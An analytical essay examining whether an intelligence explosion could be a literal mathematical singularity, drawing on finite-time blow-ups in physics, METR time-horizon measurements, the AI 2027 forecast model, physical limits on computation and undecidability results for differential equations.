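Physicists often find infinities in their equations, but they rarely conclude that something in the world is infinite. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), the astrophysicist Piet Hut gives the example of the atom. When physicists learned that an atom has a positive nucleus with negative electrons around it, they first pictured the electrons circling the nucleus as planets circle the sun. But a circling electron should lose energy by giving off radiation. A quick calculation showed that it would crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, reaching zero distance, where the attraction would be infinitely strong.

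A model can imply an exact date for a singularity that never happens. The classical model of the atom has a finite-time singularity, and physicists could calculate its date. The cube of the electron's distance from the nucleus falls linearly to zero, just as 1/A^ε does in the growth law. But atoms don't collapse, and Hut notes that nobody took "atoms as singularities" for a realistic prediction. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over a few decades they built quantum theory, in which the infinity does not appear.

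Jones gives a milder example from his own field, the physics of polymers, which are long chain molecules. Sam Edwards founded the field by treating a polymer as a line that wiggles at every scale. This produces infinities because the model includes wiggles smaller than atoms, which a real chain doesn't have. Jones quotes Edwards as saying, "I know there are atoms down there, but I don't care," and the theory works very well at scales larger than an atom. An infinity therefore shows that a model fails somewhere, but not how much of it fails. Edwards's model fails only at the scale of atoms, whereas the planetary model of the atom was wrong from the first instant.

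Ord hopes for something like the polymer case. He doubts that anyone modelling an intelligence explosion expects AI capability to become infinite. The modellers expect that hyperbolic growth might fit a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives, until A comes near some upper limit. If that limit is many orders of magnitude away, a hyperbola could be accurate only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capability. On this view, t* limits how long the model can apply. If the growth law holds now, something it leaves out must take over before t*.

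The date of a singularity does not show what will come after it. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes two readings of a singularity in a curve fitted to history. Some researchers take it as a sign that growth is unsustainable and must slow down, while others, especially in Big History, expect a transition to something new. The mathematics is consistent with both readings. Hut goes further, writing that a singularity hints at new knowledge to come and "doesn't tell us anything more than that".

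Hut's essay needs two corrections. He blames talk of a technological singularity on people who extrapolate exponential trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Extending an exponential too far is a mistake, but it never leads to a division by zero. He also writes that singularities in physics have "always" been harbingers of new physics, but this is not settled for gravity.

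According to Quanta Magazine's *Singularities in Space-Time Prove Hard to Kill* (2025), most physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to remove the singularities of general relativity, but a series of theorems has made them harder to remove. Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that singularities must form if light is trapped and energy is never negative. Aron Wall extended the result in 2010 to a world with quantum particles, where energy can be negative, and in 2025 Raphael Bousso extended it to a world in which those particles also bend space and time slightly. Bousso had to assume an unlimited variety of particles, so his theorem doesn't settle the matter for the real universe. Penrose's theorem is about a light ray whose path comes to an end, and it doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. A physicist can therefore expect these singularities to survive and still doubt that anything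 in nature is infinite.

### Tame and wild singularities

The word also has more than one meaning in mathematics. Only some mathematical singularities are easy to predict, which matters for the argument that a singularity must be unpredictable.

The singularity of 1/(1 − t) is a well-behaved kind called a pole. Suppose someone knows that growth follows dA/dt = A², the law with ε = 1 and k = 1, but doesn't know the current value of t. One measurement of A is enough to calculate the time left, which is always 1/A. Someone who doesn't know k needs two measurements. If A is 1 at the start and 2 after half a year, then 1/A has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and since it falls in a straight line, it will reach zero one year after the start. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, call such a singularity "movable" because its date depends on the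 starting value. Kelly's argument fails here because the time left on this hyperbola is always twice the current doubling time.

The formula for a pole still gives values after the singularity. After t = 1, 1/(1 − t) is negative, while 1/(1 − t)², the corresponding formula for ε = 0.5, is positive, as if the quantity came back down from infinity in a mirror image of its rise. Neither is a credible forecast, but because the formulas continue past the singularity, a pole is the wrong image for a future that mathematics can't describe.

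Johansen and Sornette mention an equation that fits that image better, dp/dt = p²/(1 − tp). If p starts at 1, it reaches only about 2.72 at t = 0.37. At that moment tp equals 1, so the denominator is zero and the speed of growth becomes infinite. The solution cannot continue beyond that date, so this is a literal singularity even though p never becomes infinite.

An essential singularity is much wilder. In any region around it, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number (the Casorati–Weierstrass theorem). The usual example is e^(1/z) at z = 0, where z is a complex number and can approach zero from any direction. From the positive side the function grows without bound, reaching about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and a number with 44 digits at z = 0.01. From the negative side it shrinks towards zero. Along the imaginary axis its size stays at 1 while its value moves around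 a circle faster and faster.

The function e^(1/z) takes the value 5, for example, at infinitely many points near zero. It equals 5 whenever z = 1/(1.609 + 2πni), where 1.609 is the natural logarithm of 5, i is the square root of −1 and n is any whole number. The point for n = 1 is 0.15 away from zero, the point for n = 100 is 0.0016 away, and larger values of n give points arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who knows only that z is very near zero can therefore infer almost nothing about the value of the function.

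An essential singularity is a far better image of unpredictability than a pole, but with two qualifications. First, history runs along a line, and the erratic behavior near an essential singularity can disappear along a single line, as it does for e^(1/z) when z is positive. It survives in a function such as sin(1/(1 − t)), which swings between −1 and 1 infinitely often before t = 1, so that close to the end a tiny error about the time completely changes the predicted value. Second, the exact values of such a function over any short stretch of time determine all the later ones up to the singularity, and therefore where the singularity is. Even though it is hard to predict what will happen near the date, a mathematician with perfect data could find the date itself in advance, just as for a pole.

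Hossenfelder thinks that von Neumann, in the conversation Ulam reported, was referring to a breakdown of predictability. Her example is e^(−1/x). As x falls to zero from the positive side, the function and all its rates of change go smoothly to zero, though the function grows without bound as x approaches zero from the negative side. Someone who extrapolated from the slope, curvature and higher rates of change at x = 0 would wrongly predict that the curve stays at zero for ever.

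Her example can be adapted to show a date that nobody could foresee. Suppose a curve is exactly zero up to some date and then follows e^(−1/x), where x is the time since that date. It has no jump or corner, and its past values give no sign that it is about to rise. Unlike an explosion, it starts slowly, reaching only 0.000045 one tenth of a unit of time after the date.

Ulam probably did not mean "singularity" in its exact mathematical sense. His sentence describes the end of human life in its familiar form, and people can sometimes foresee an ending.

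### The case for the literal meaning

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, defends the literal meaning of "singularity". The paper distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. People measure intelligence in different ways, so they will disagree about when machines have met the weak definition. If a strong singularity happened, everyone would have to agree that it had, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes any threshold.

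Kendiukhov accepts that AI cannot become infinite, and defends the model as an approximation. A vertical asymptote can represent an abrupt change of regime, and a formula can be accurate over a limited interval, as Sergey Kapitza's hyperbolic model of world population was for a time. According to *Financial bubbles* (2014), natural scientists use models with a finite-time singularity to describe important physical phenomena, while economists automatically discard them. Kendiukhov also claims that extreme acceleration is impossible without a finite-time singularity. This is too strong, since growth at a rate proportional to A log A is double exponential but stays finite at every date.

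A similar exchange took place under Hossenfelder's post. A reader called Xerxes argued that the equation for self-improving technology does become infinite at a finite date, and that this marks the breakdown of the theory, as at the centre of a black hole. Hossenfelder replied that a theory that diverges is outside the range where it applies. She said her complaint was about the word, not the idea, and the two hardly disagreed about what would happen in the world.

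The strongest practical point in favour of the literal definition is that, in Kendiukhov's basic model, the date hardly depends on how large an advantage over people counts as a singularity. Kendiukhov measures AI by computer performance, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that human designers are 100 times as capable as the machines of 2019. Machines draw level after about ten years and take over the designing. Growth then follows the law with ε = 1, and A becomes infinite 2.2 years later, around 2030 or 2031. Kendiukhov offers this as an illustration and an early bound, not as a best guess. In the model, the machines become a thousand times as capable as people less than a day before the blow-up date, so two forecasters who disagreed about whether a singularity needs a thousandfold or a millionfold advantage would name almost the same date. If growth had stayed exponential, with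 the same doubling time, their dates would be 15 years apart.

This advantage depends on strong feedback. In the earlier example, where ε = 0.1, growth starts at 10% a year and the blow-up comes after a century, A reaches a thousand times its starting value after 50 years, a million times after 75 and a trillion times after 94. The choice of level therefore changes the date by decades, and the blow-up date is no longer a good approximation for all of them.

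The difficulty of measuring intelligence also affects any calculation of t*. In Kendiukhov's model, each factor of ten in the gap between people and machines adds about five years to the exponential stage. Kendiukhov finds this reassuring, because even an error of a factor of 100,000 would shift the date by less than 25 years. But the estimates he cites for the computing power of the human brain range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, a difference of nearly sixty years in the model.

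## Whether anything about intelligence could become infinite

A growth law can give a blow-up date only for a quantity with a numerical scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord points out that people disagree even about what to measure. Most AI researchers test many separate skills and measure the share of tasks a system solves. François Chollet, who designs tests for AI, argues instead that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, so a score should depend on how much data and computing the system needed. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the ranking wouldn't show whether the top system is twice or a thousand times as intelligent as the next, and a growth law needs that number.

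Chess has a good numerical scale, but it is still unclear whether chess programs improve linearly or exponentially. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic number, playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds directly. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year is improving linearly in Elo, but its strength is growing exponentially, by 78% a year. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better, and overall measures of AI have the same problem.

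### What a change of scale can do

Walsh's objection, that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, doesn't rule out a blow-up. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm, though the logarithm reaches any given level later.

| t | A = 1/(1 − t) | log A | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
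| 0.99 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. If one of them blows up, the other does too, on the same date. But one can grow super-exponentially when the other does not, since a quantity can grow faster than every exponential while its logarithm rises quite slowly.

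Unlike the others, the last column can't go above 1, though it puts systems in the same order as A. On this scale the hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches 1 at t = 1 instead of going to infinity. Someone who had only used this scale would see steady progress towards a maximum.

Changing the scale can also create a singularity where there was none. Exponential growth, 2^t, reaches 1,024 at t = 10 and keeps growing. If it is measured as 1/(1,024 − 2^t) instead, the measurement becomes infinite at t = 10, though nothing unusual happens to the thing being measured. A blow-up date is therefore informative only if there is a reason to use that scale or a similar one.

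### Perfect reliability as an infinity

Some reasonable scales reach infinity at an achievable level of performance. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI does hour-long tasks and gets 90% of them right, so it fails once every 10 hours on average, and its accuracy then rises by half a percentage point a month.

| Month | Accuracy | Mean time between failures (hours) |
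|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 95% | 20 |
| 18 | 99% | 100 |
| 19 | 99.5% | 200 |
| 19.9 | 99.95% | 2,000 |
| 20 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column follows a hyperbola, with ε = 1 and a blow-up date 20 months away. At that date the AI stops making mistakes on these tasks. This may be very hard to achieve, but it is not paradoxical.

Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the scale of measurement and disappears when a different scale is used. The infinity in the equations at a black hole's horizon is of this kind, but the one at its centre is not.

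Real systems may never reach the date in the table. If an AI's error rate halves every six months, its mean time between failures doubles every six months, which is ordinary exponential growth. That time would become infinite only if the error rate reached exactly zero, which no test could confirm. Even after a thousand tasks without a mistake, a statistician could rule out only error rates above about 0.3%, so the mean time between failures might still be as short as 330 hours.

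### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress has the same feature. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, grades tasks, mostly in software, by how long a human expert takes to do them. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

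Suppose an AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, averaging one per 20 hours' worth of human work. Its chance of finishing a task halves with each extra 13.9 hours of task length, so its 50% horizon is 13.9 hours. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles the horizon, and with no fatal mistakes the horizon is infinite.

Ord stresses that an infinite horizon would mean little. The AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, but it could still lack creativity, or the ability to learn from a few examples or to keep learning on the job. Another AI might solve much harder problems with less computation. An infinite horizon also wouldn't by itself shorten the next round of AI development, because it measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work.

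The horizon has grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

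On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

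METR also added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design tests that it could use in its own research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. METR's finding fits Ord's suspicion that an AI could become perfect at such problems, or have unlimited computing power, and still fall short of people at work that a computer can't check.

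A model's time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's tests with data OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam takes the gap as evidence that the famous charts mislead people about what AI can do. The gap does show that no model has a single time horizon. METR's own measurements support this, since AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a change of tasks as a slight change in the quantity METR is estimating.

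Even on METR's tasks, a tenfold increase in the horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how hard the tasks are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbs steadily outside that range, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An exponential trend in the horizon could therefore hide a slowdown or a speed-up in the underlying ability.

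The doubling time is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would not affect the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same number. A bias that grew with task length would affect it, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one. The newest models' horizons are also the most sensitive to the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered them by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

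METR tested whether the trend looks like a blow-up and found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. This is evidence only about those years, and whether there is a blow-up depends on what happens after them. A 99% horizon would show most clearly whether AI was approaching perfection, but METR doesn't report one because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

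### The curve in AI 2027

One influential forecast did let the time horizon become infinite. AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. An accompanying model forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder. In that model, the time horizon could grow exponentially or super-exponentially. In the super-exponential case, each doubling took about 10% less time than the one before.

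If the first doubling takes time D, the second takes 0.9D, the third 0.81D, and so on. The total is D/(1 − 0.9), or 10D, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. In the notation used above for growth laws, ε is about 0.15. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes five months.

| Doublings | Months elapsed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour |
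| 10 | 33 | 6 months of full-time work |
| 20 | 44 | 520 years of full-time work |
| 30 | 48 | 540,000 years of full-time work |
| no end | 50 | infinite |

Well before month 50, the horizon becomes longer than a human career, and from then on METR could not time a person doing a task that long.

A sensible argument for a curve of this kind is that people can keep a project going for years because they notice and repair their mistakes, so their chance of success need not keep falling as tasks get longer. If an AI became as good at this, its success rate might never drop below 50%, however long the task. Its horizon would then be infinite even though its ability was finite. An exponential curve could not describe this, because it stays finite at every date.

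The argument doesn't support the figure of 10%, though, and the date depends on it. The horizon in the example becomes infinite after 100 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, but after 25 months if each takes 20% less.

Present ability also has surprisingly little effect on the curve's forecast. Suppose the AI's horizon starts at one second instead of one hour, 3,600 times shorter, with the same five-month first doubling. On an exponential, it would reach a year of full-time work almost five years later. On the 10% curve, the delay is only 11 months, and the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not change.

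In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) disputed the case for super-exponential growth, among other things. Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, had given that kind of growth a 45% chance, not counting any speed-up from AI doing AI research. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted some of its points and promised to change the write-up. In their full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the model was bad.

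The forecasters kept using the horizon for a while. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. They were forecasting the arrival of what they call an Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had thought this would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut the requirement to one year after seeing Opus 4.6.

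By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were much more critical of the method, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it has "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. Forecasts also vary enormously because people disagree strongly about how super-exponential the trend should be. Lifland and his colleagues thus concede much of the case against using the curve to set a date, but not that the curve itself is wrong.

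Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now prefer to forecast from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they subtract 1, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend to the uplift they would expect from an Automated Coder, which is a finite number. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier again and emphasised the pace of progress rather than the length of tasks.

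### Physical limits on computing

A time horizon can be infinite because the rate of mistakes can be zero. A machine would have to carry out infinitely many operations in a finite time to have infinite computing power, and several laws of physics are obstacles to this.

One limit concerns energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information gives off at least kT log 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A machine that used the whole output of the sun, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, could erase at most about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second at that temperature. Cooling it to 3 degrees above absolute zero would raise the limit a hundredfold.

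Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so engineers could in principle avoid it by building "reversible" computers, which never erase anything. But quantum mechanics also limits how many distinct steps a system can take per second, in proportion to its energy. A kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, can take at most about 5 × 10^50 steps per second.

Memory has a limit too. According to the Bekenstein bound, the information in a region can't exceed a fixed multiple of its radius times the energy inside it. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Adding matter raises the maximum, but only until the sphere collapses into a black hole. A sphere with a radius of one metre collapses at about 113 times the mass of the Earth, when the maximum is 1.7 × 10^70 bits.

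A machine could try to get around both limits by growing, but it can't spread faster than light. If it filled all the space it could reach at a constant density, its size would increase with the cube of time, so in ten times as long it would reach a thousand times the volume. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth, so total computing power would have to stop growing exponentially long before any question of infinity arose. Ord makes the same point about resources. The solar system has one of the roughly 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and growth beyond it would be slow.

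Better algorithms don't remove the limits, even in the economic models where A stands for efficiency. Suppose answering a question now takes a trillion operations. Better software might reduce that to a thousand, but not below one, so efficiency on that question can improve at most a trillionfold.

Together, these limits mean that a machine can have only finitely many distinguishable states by any given date. If a scale gives each of those states a finite score, the machine can't exceed the highest of those scores. An infinite score is possible only if the scale assigns infinity to something a finite machine can do, such as making no mistakes. So if known physics is right, a blow-up in any measure of machine intelligence could only be a coordinate singularity. New physics might change this, but then the case for a literal singularity would depend on a discovery nobody has made.

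### How much room the limits leave

These limits are far above what computers can do today. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. An operation on numbers involves many bits, but even if each one erases a thousand, chips could still become about 240,000 times as efficient. The energy supply could grow far more, since the sun gives off about 10^14 times as much power as the world's electricity supply. Together, these two factors would let computing power grow more than 10^19-fold, or about 64 doublings, even without better algorithms.

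Nobody knows how much of that room AI could use. Ord lists several lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program. Training data may lack information that a system needs, especially knowledge that people never put into words. An intelligence explosion could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Even a machine at the highest ceiling would not be all-knowing, because it would still need experiments to learn facts about the world and would still fail to predict chaotic systems. Ord therefore warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level.

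A ceiling can leave the date of the steepest growth almost unchanged. For example, the law with ε = 1 that starts at A = 1, growing at 10% a year, becomes infinite after ten years. Multiplying the speed of growth by (1 − A/1,000,000) adds a ceiling at a million. At first this slows growth by one part in a million. When A reaches 10,000, about eight hours before the ten-year mark, it slows growth by 1%. A passes 500,000 about an hour after the ten-year mark and reaches 99.9% of the ceiling within another hour. A minimum generation time would stretch those last hours considerably, because companies need more than a few hours to train a new model. Without that minimum, a forecaster who used the pure hyperbola would wrongly predict infinity but would still predict the time of this curve's steepest growth to within hours.

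## Whether finite knowledge makes the date unknowable

Even a forecaster who wrongly expects infinity can get the date of the steepest growth almost right, as in the example with a ceiling at a million. If the finite-knowledge argument is sound, nobody could do the same for a true singularity. People mostly make this argument in passing, without setting out its steps, so the version below is a reconstruction:

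1. Intelligence becomes infinite at t*.
2. Before t*, intelligence is finite, so knowledge is finite too.
3. Knowing t* requires knowledge that nobody has until t*.
4. Therefore nobody can know t* in advance.

If known physics is right, the argument's first step is false, because a machine's intelligence could become infinite only on a scale that assigns infinity to some finite achievement. There would then be no date t* to know. But people who use the argument think the date would be unknowable even if intelligence did become infinite, so the other steps need testing too.

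### Knowing when and knowing what

The second step is true, but knowledge is finite at every date under any kind of growth, including exponential growth, and under no growth at all. Astronomers have finite knowledge and can date eclipses centuries ahead. People can also reason about something infinite without infinite knowledge. For example, a short proof shows that a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to 1, and a reader can follow it without adding infinitely many numbers.

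The third step fails in the simplest model of a singularity. Someone who knows that growth follows dA/dt = A² needs only today's value of A, called A₀, to work out that the blow-up comes at time 1/A₀ from today. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020), a paper on proving facts about such equations, gives a similar example whose solution has v₀ + t in the denominator, where v₀ is a starting value. If v₀ is −3, the solution blows up at t = 3, and if v₀ is positive, it never does. In both examples, the forecaster has all the necessary information at the start.

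The third step probably seems plausible because it is easy to confuse knowing when something will happen with knowing what it will be like. Yudkowsky noticed a related confusion in the early 2000s, which he described in the mailing-list post *Re: What is the singularity?* He wrote that a hyperbola fitted world population better than an exponential did, and that it went to infinity in 2029. People easily confused this infinity with Vinge's singularity, although the population curve had nothing to do with superhuman minds.

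The third step is true if "knowing" t* means knowing it to infinitely many decimal places, but nobody knows the time of the next eclipse in that sense either. The step is also nearly true if "knowing" means having observations that guarantee a blow-up, since no record of past growth can guarantee one.

Observing growth up to a finite level can establish the earliest possible date of a blow-up but not the latest. Suppose forecasters have confirmed the law dA/dt = A² from A = 1 to A = 1,000 and know nothing about growth beyond that. A reaches 1,000 at t = 0.999, so the blow-up cannot come before then. If the law continues to hold, the blow-up comes at t = 1. If growth above 1,000 is faster than the law predicts, the blow-up comes slightly sooner, but if growth slows, it might come a century later or never.

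### An exact day and a range of years

Someone who calls the date unknowable may mean that nobody can name the exact day, or may be making the much stronger claim that nobody can justify even a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the singularity happens in each period.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* gives the analogy of a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. According to quantum theory, nobody can predict when an atom will decay, however much they know about it. But the probability of an explosion within any given period can be calculated exactly. If the trigger is a single atom with a half-life of ten years, the chance is about 7% in the first year, 50% within ten years and 75% within twenty. Transpolitica uses the analogy to argue that an unpredictable event can still be urgent.

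In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge also gave a range, writing that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". This is an informal probability distribution, with most of the probability in a 25-year window. AI has no known half-life, so a forecaster must get the probabilities from models, past trends and judgment. These probabilities may be badly wrong, but an argument that nobody can name the exact day does not show that they must be.

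### Growth laws whose date no computer can find

The law dA/dt = A² is unusually easy to solve. For some other laws, finite knowledge is not enough, even for a forecaster who has the exact law and the exact starting values. The proof depends on a result Alan Turing published in 1936. Some computer programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run for ever. Turing showed that no general procedure can take any program and work out which it will do. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

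Graça, Buescu and Campagnolo (2007) proved a similar result about blow-up in *Boundedness of the domain of definition is undecidable for polynomial ODEs*. They studied systems of equations in which each quantity's rate of change is a polynomial, a formula that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. They showed that no general procedure can decide whether the solution of such a system exists only for a limited time.

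Their proof starts by making the equations imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Suppose the tape contains the digits 3, 7, 5, 2 and the machine is reading the 5. One number, 25, records the digit being read and the digit to its right, in reverse order. A second number, 37, records the digits to its left, and a third records the machine's internal state. The equations move these three numbers smoothly from their values at one step to their values at the next.

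A smooth system lands only near whole numbers, and these small errors could ruin the imitation. The same three mathematicians explain the remedy in detail in a longer paper, *Computational bounds on polynomial differential equations* (2008). They repeatedly apply the function x − 0.2 sin(2πx), which pulls a number towards the nearest whole one. One application turns 5.2 into about 5.01.

Graça and his co-authors then add a quantity B that, apart from a minus sign, follows the law of hyperbolic growth with ε = 1, dB/dt = kB². The value of k depends on the state of the machine. While the machine is running, k is at most −3/16, so B shrinks. Once the machine halts, k is at least 3/16, so 1/B falls steadily to zero and B becomes infinite. B therefore blows up if and only if the machine halts. A general procedure for predicting blow-ups could then be used to predict whether any program halts,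 which Turing proved impossible.

The difficulty remains even if the law never changes. Graça and colleagues used a small Turing machine, with four states and six symbols, to build a single system of polynomial equations, with no power higher than 56, for which no procedure can decide from the starting values alone whether the solution blows up. Huynh (2024), in *A simple geometric construction of an ODE with undecidable blow-ups*, found a simpler system with the same property, though its equations are smooth but not polynomial. Huynh calls the result "natural and expected", given how complicated such equations can be. According to *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026), many undecidability results rest on the observation that a complicated enough system can imitate a Turing machine.

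None of this applies to a polynomial law for a single quantity, dA/dt = f(A). If A is growing, it never gets past a level where f(A) is zero. If there is no such level above the starting value, A blows up when the highest power of A in the formula is 2 or more, and otherwise keeps growing without a blow-up. Graça and colleagues point out that such equations reduce to an integral that a computer can solve. The same integral gave t* for the growth laws above. Linear systems are exempt too, because their solutions never blow up. The growth law with exponent ε is not always a polynomial, but a one-line formula gives its date.

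A less interesting kind of undecidability does affect ε. The 2008 paper gives the equation dx/dt = α(x² − 1)t, with x = 3 at the start. The solution blows up if α is positive but not if α is zero. A computer that calculates α digit by digit and finds only zeros can never rule out a nonzero digit later. The paper avoids this difficulty by allowing only coefficients that a computer can compare exactly, and shows that the problem is still undecidable. Forecasters can't avoid it, because no measurement could show that ε is exactly zero. But a measurement that puts ε close to zero would leave only distant blow-ups possible. If growth starts at 10% a year with A₀ = 1, and ε is no more than 0.01, a blow-up is at least a thousand years away.

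Mathematicians can still settle many individual cases when the general problem is undecidable. Huynh notes that numerical methods can sometimes prove rigorously that a solution will blow up. Huynh also describes how Terence Tao constructed a blow-up in a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. Tao speculated that one could "program" a solution towards blow-up, much as in the proof above. Li and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI produced an AI-generated proof, with a computer-checkable version, of a blow-up in the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The proof doesn't cover fluids without such a force.

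A deadline can also make an undecidable question decidable. It may be impossible to work out whether a program ever halts, but anyone can run it for a million steps and see whether it halts by then. Most questions about the date of a singularity have a deadline, such as the end of the century, so a forecaster who had the right equations could try to run them forward to that deadline. The computer would have to run faster than the world for the result to count as a forecast, but that is a problem of speed rather than undecidability.

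### A date that is itself uncomputable

A result by Graça, Zhong and Buescu (2011), in *Computability, noncomputability and undecidability of maximal intervals of IVPs*, is closer still to the finite-knowledge argument. They constructed a growth law for a single quantity that has a definite blow-up date, but no computer can calculate that date to arbitrary accuracy. The law is not a polynomial, so the exemption described above does not apply.

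One can build such a law by numbering all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, running them side by side, and recording each program's number when it halts. If the first three numbers recorded are 3, 1 and 6, x takes 1/2³ of a unit of time to rise from 0 to 1, then 1/2¹ to rise from 1 to 2, and 1/2⁶ to rise from 2 to 3. Each later program that halts sets the time for the next rise in the same way. Since infinitely many programs halt, x passes every finite level, and t* is the sum of all these times.

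The first three intervals add up to about 0.64 units of time, so t* must be later than that. If all the other programs halted too, the total would be 1, so t* can't be later than 1. To narrow the range much further, a forecaster would need to know whether program 2 halts, because its halting would add a quarter of a unit. A mathematician might settle that case, but no general procedure can determine whether each program halts.

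For this law, the third step of the finite-knowledge argument is nearly true. Even someone who knows the law and the starting point completely cannot calculate the date as precisely as they like. They can still work out that it lies between 0.64 and 1, and so forecast it as a range.

Graça, Zhong and Buescu also proved a more general result for a very wide class of laws. A computer can follow the solution forward in short steps, checking that each step is safe before taking it. This gives a series of dates, each later than the last, that approach t*, but in general there may be no way to calculate how close they are. Similarly, the forecasters who had confirmed their law only up to 1,000 could establish an earliest date but not a latest one.

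The law above has an uncomputable date because its inventors wrote the answers to infinitely many halting problems into it. An economist's model of AI research is very unlikely to have this property by accident.

### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Mathematicians can start from a growth law, but AI forecasters have to find out what the law is. Progress depends partly on new ideas, which suggests a much better version of the third step, that knowing the date would require knowing ideas nobody has had yet.

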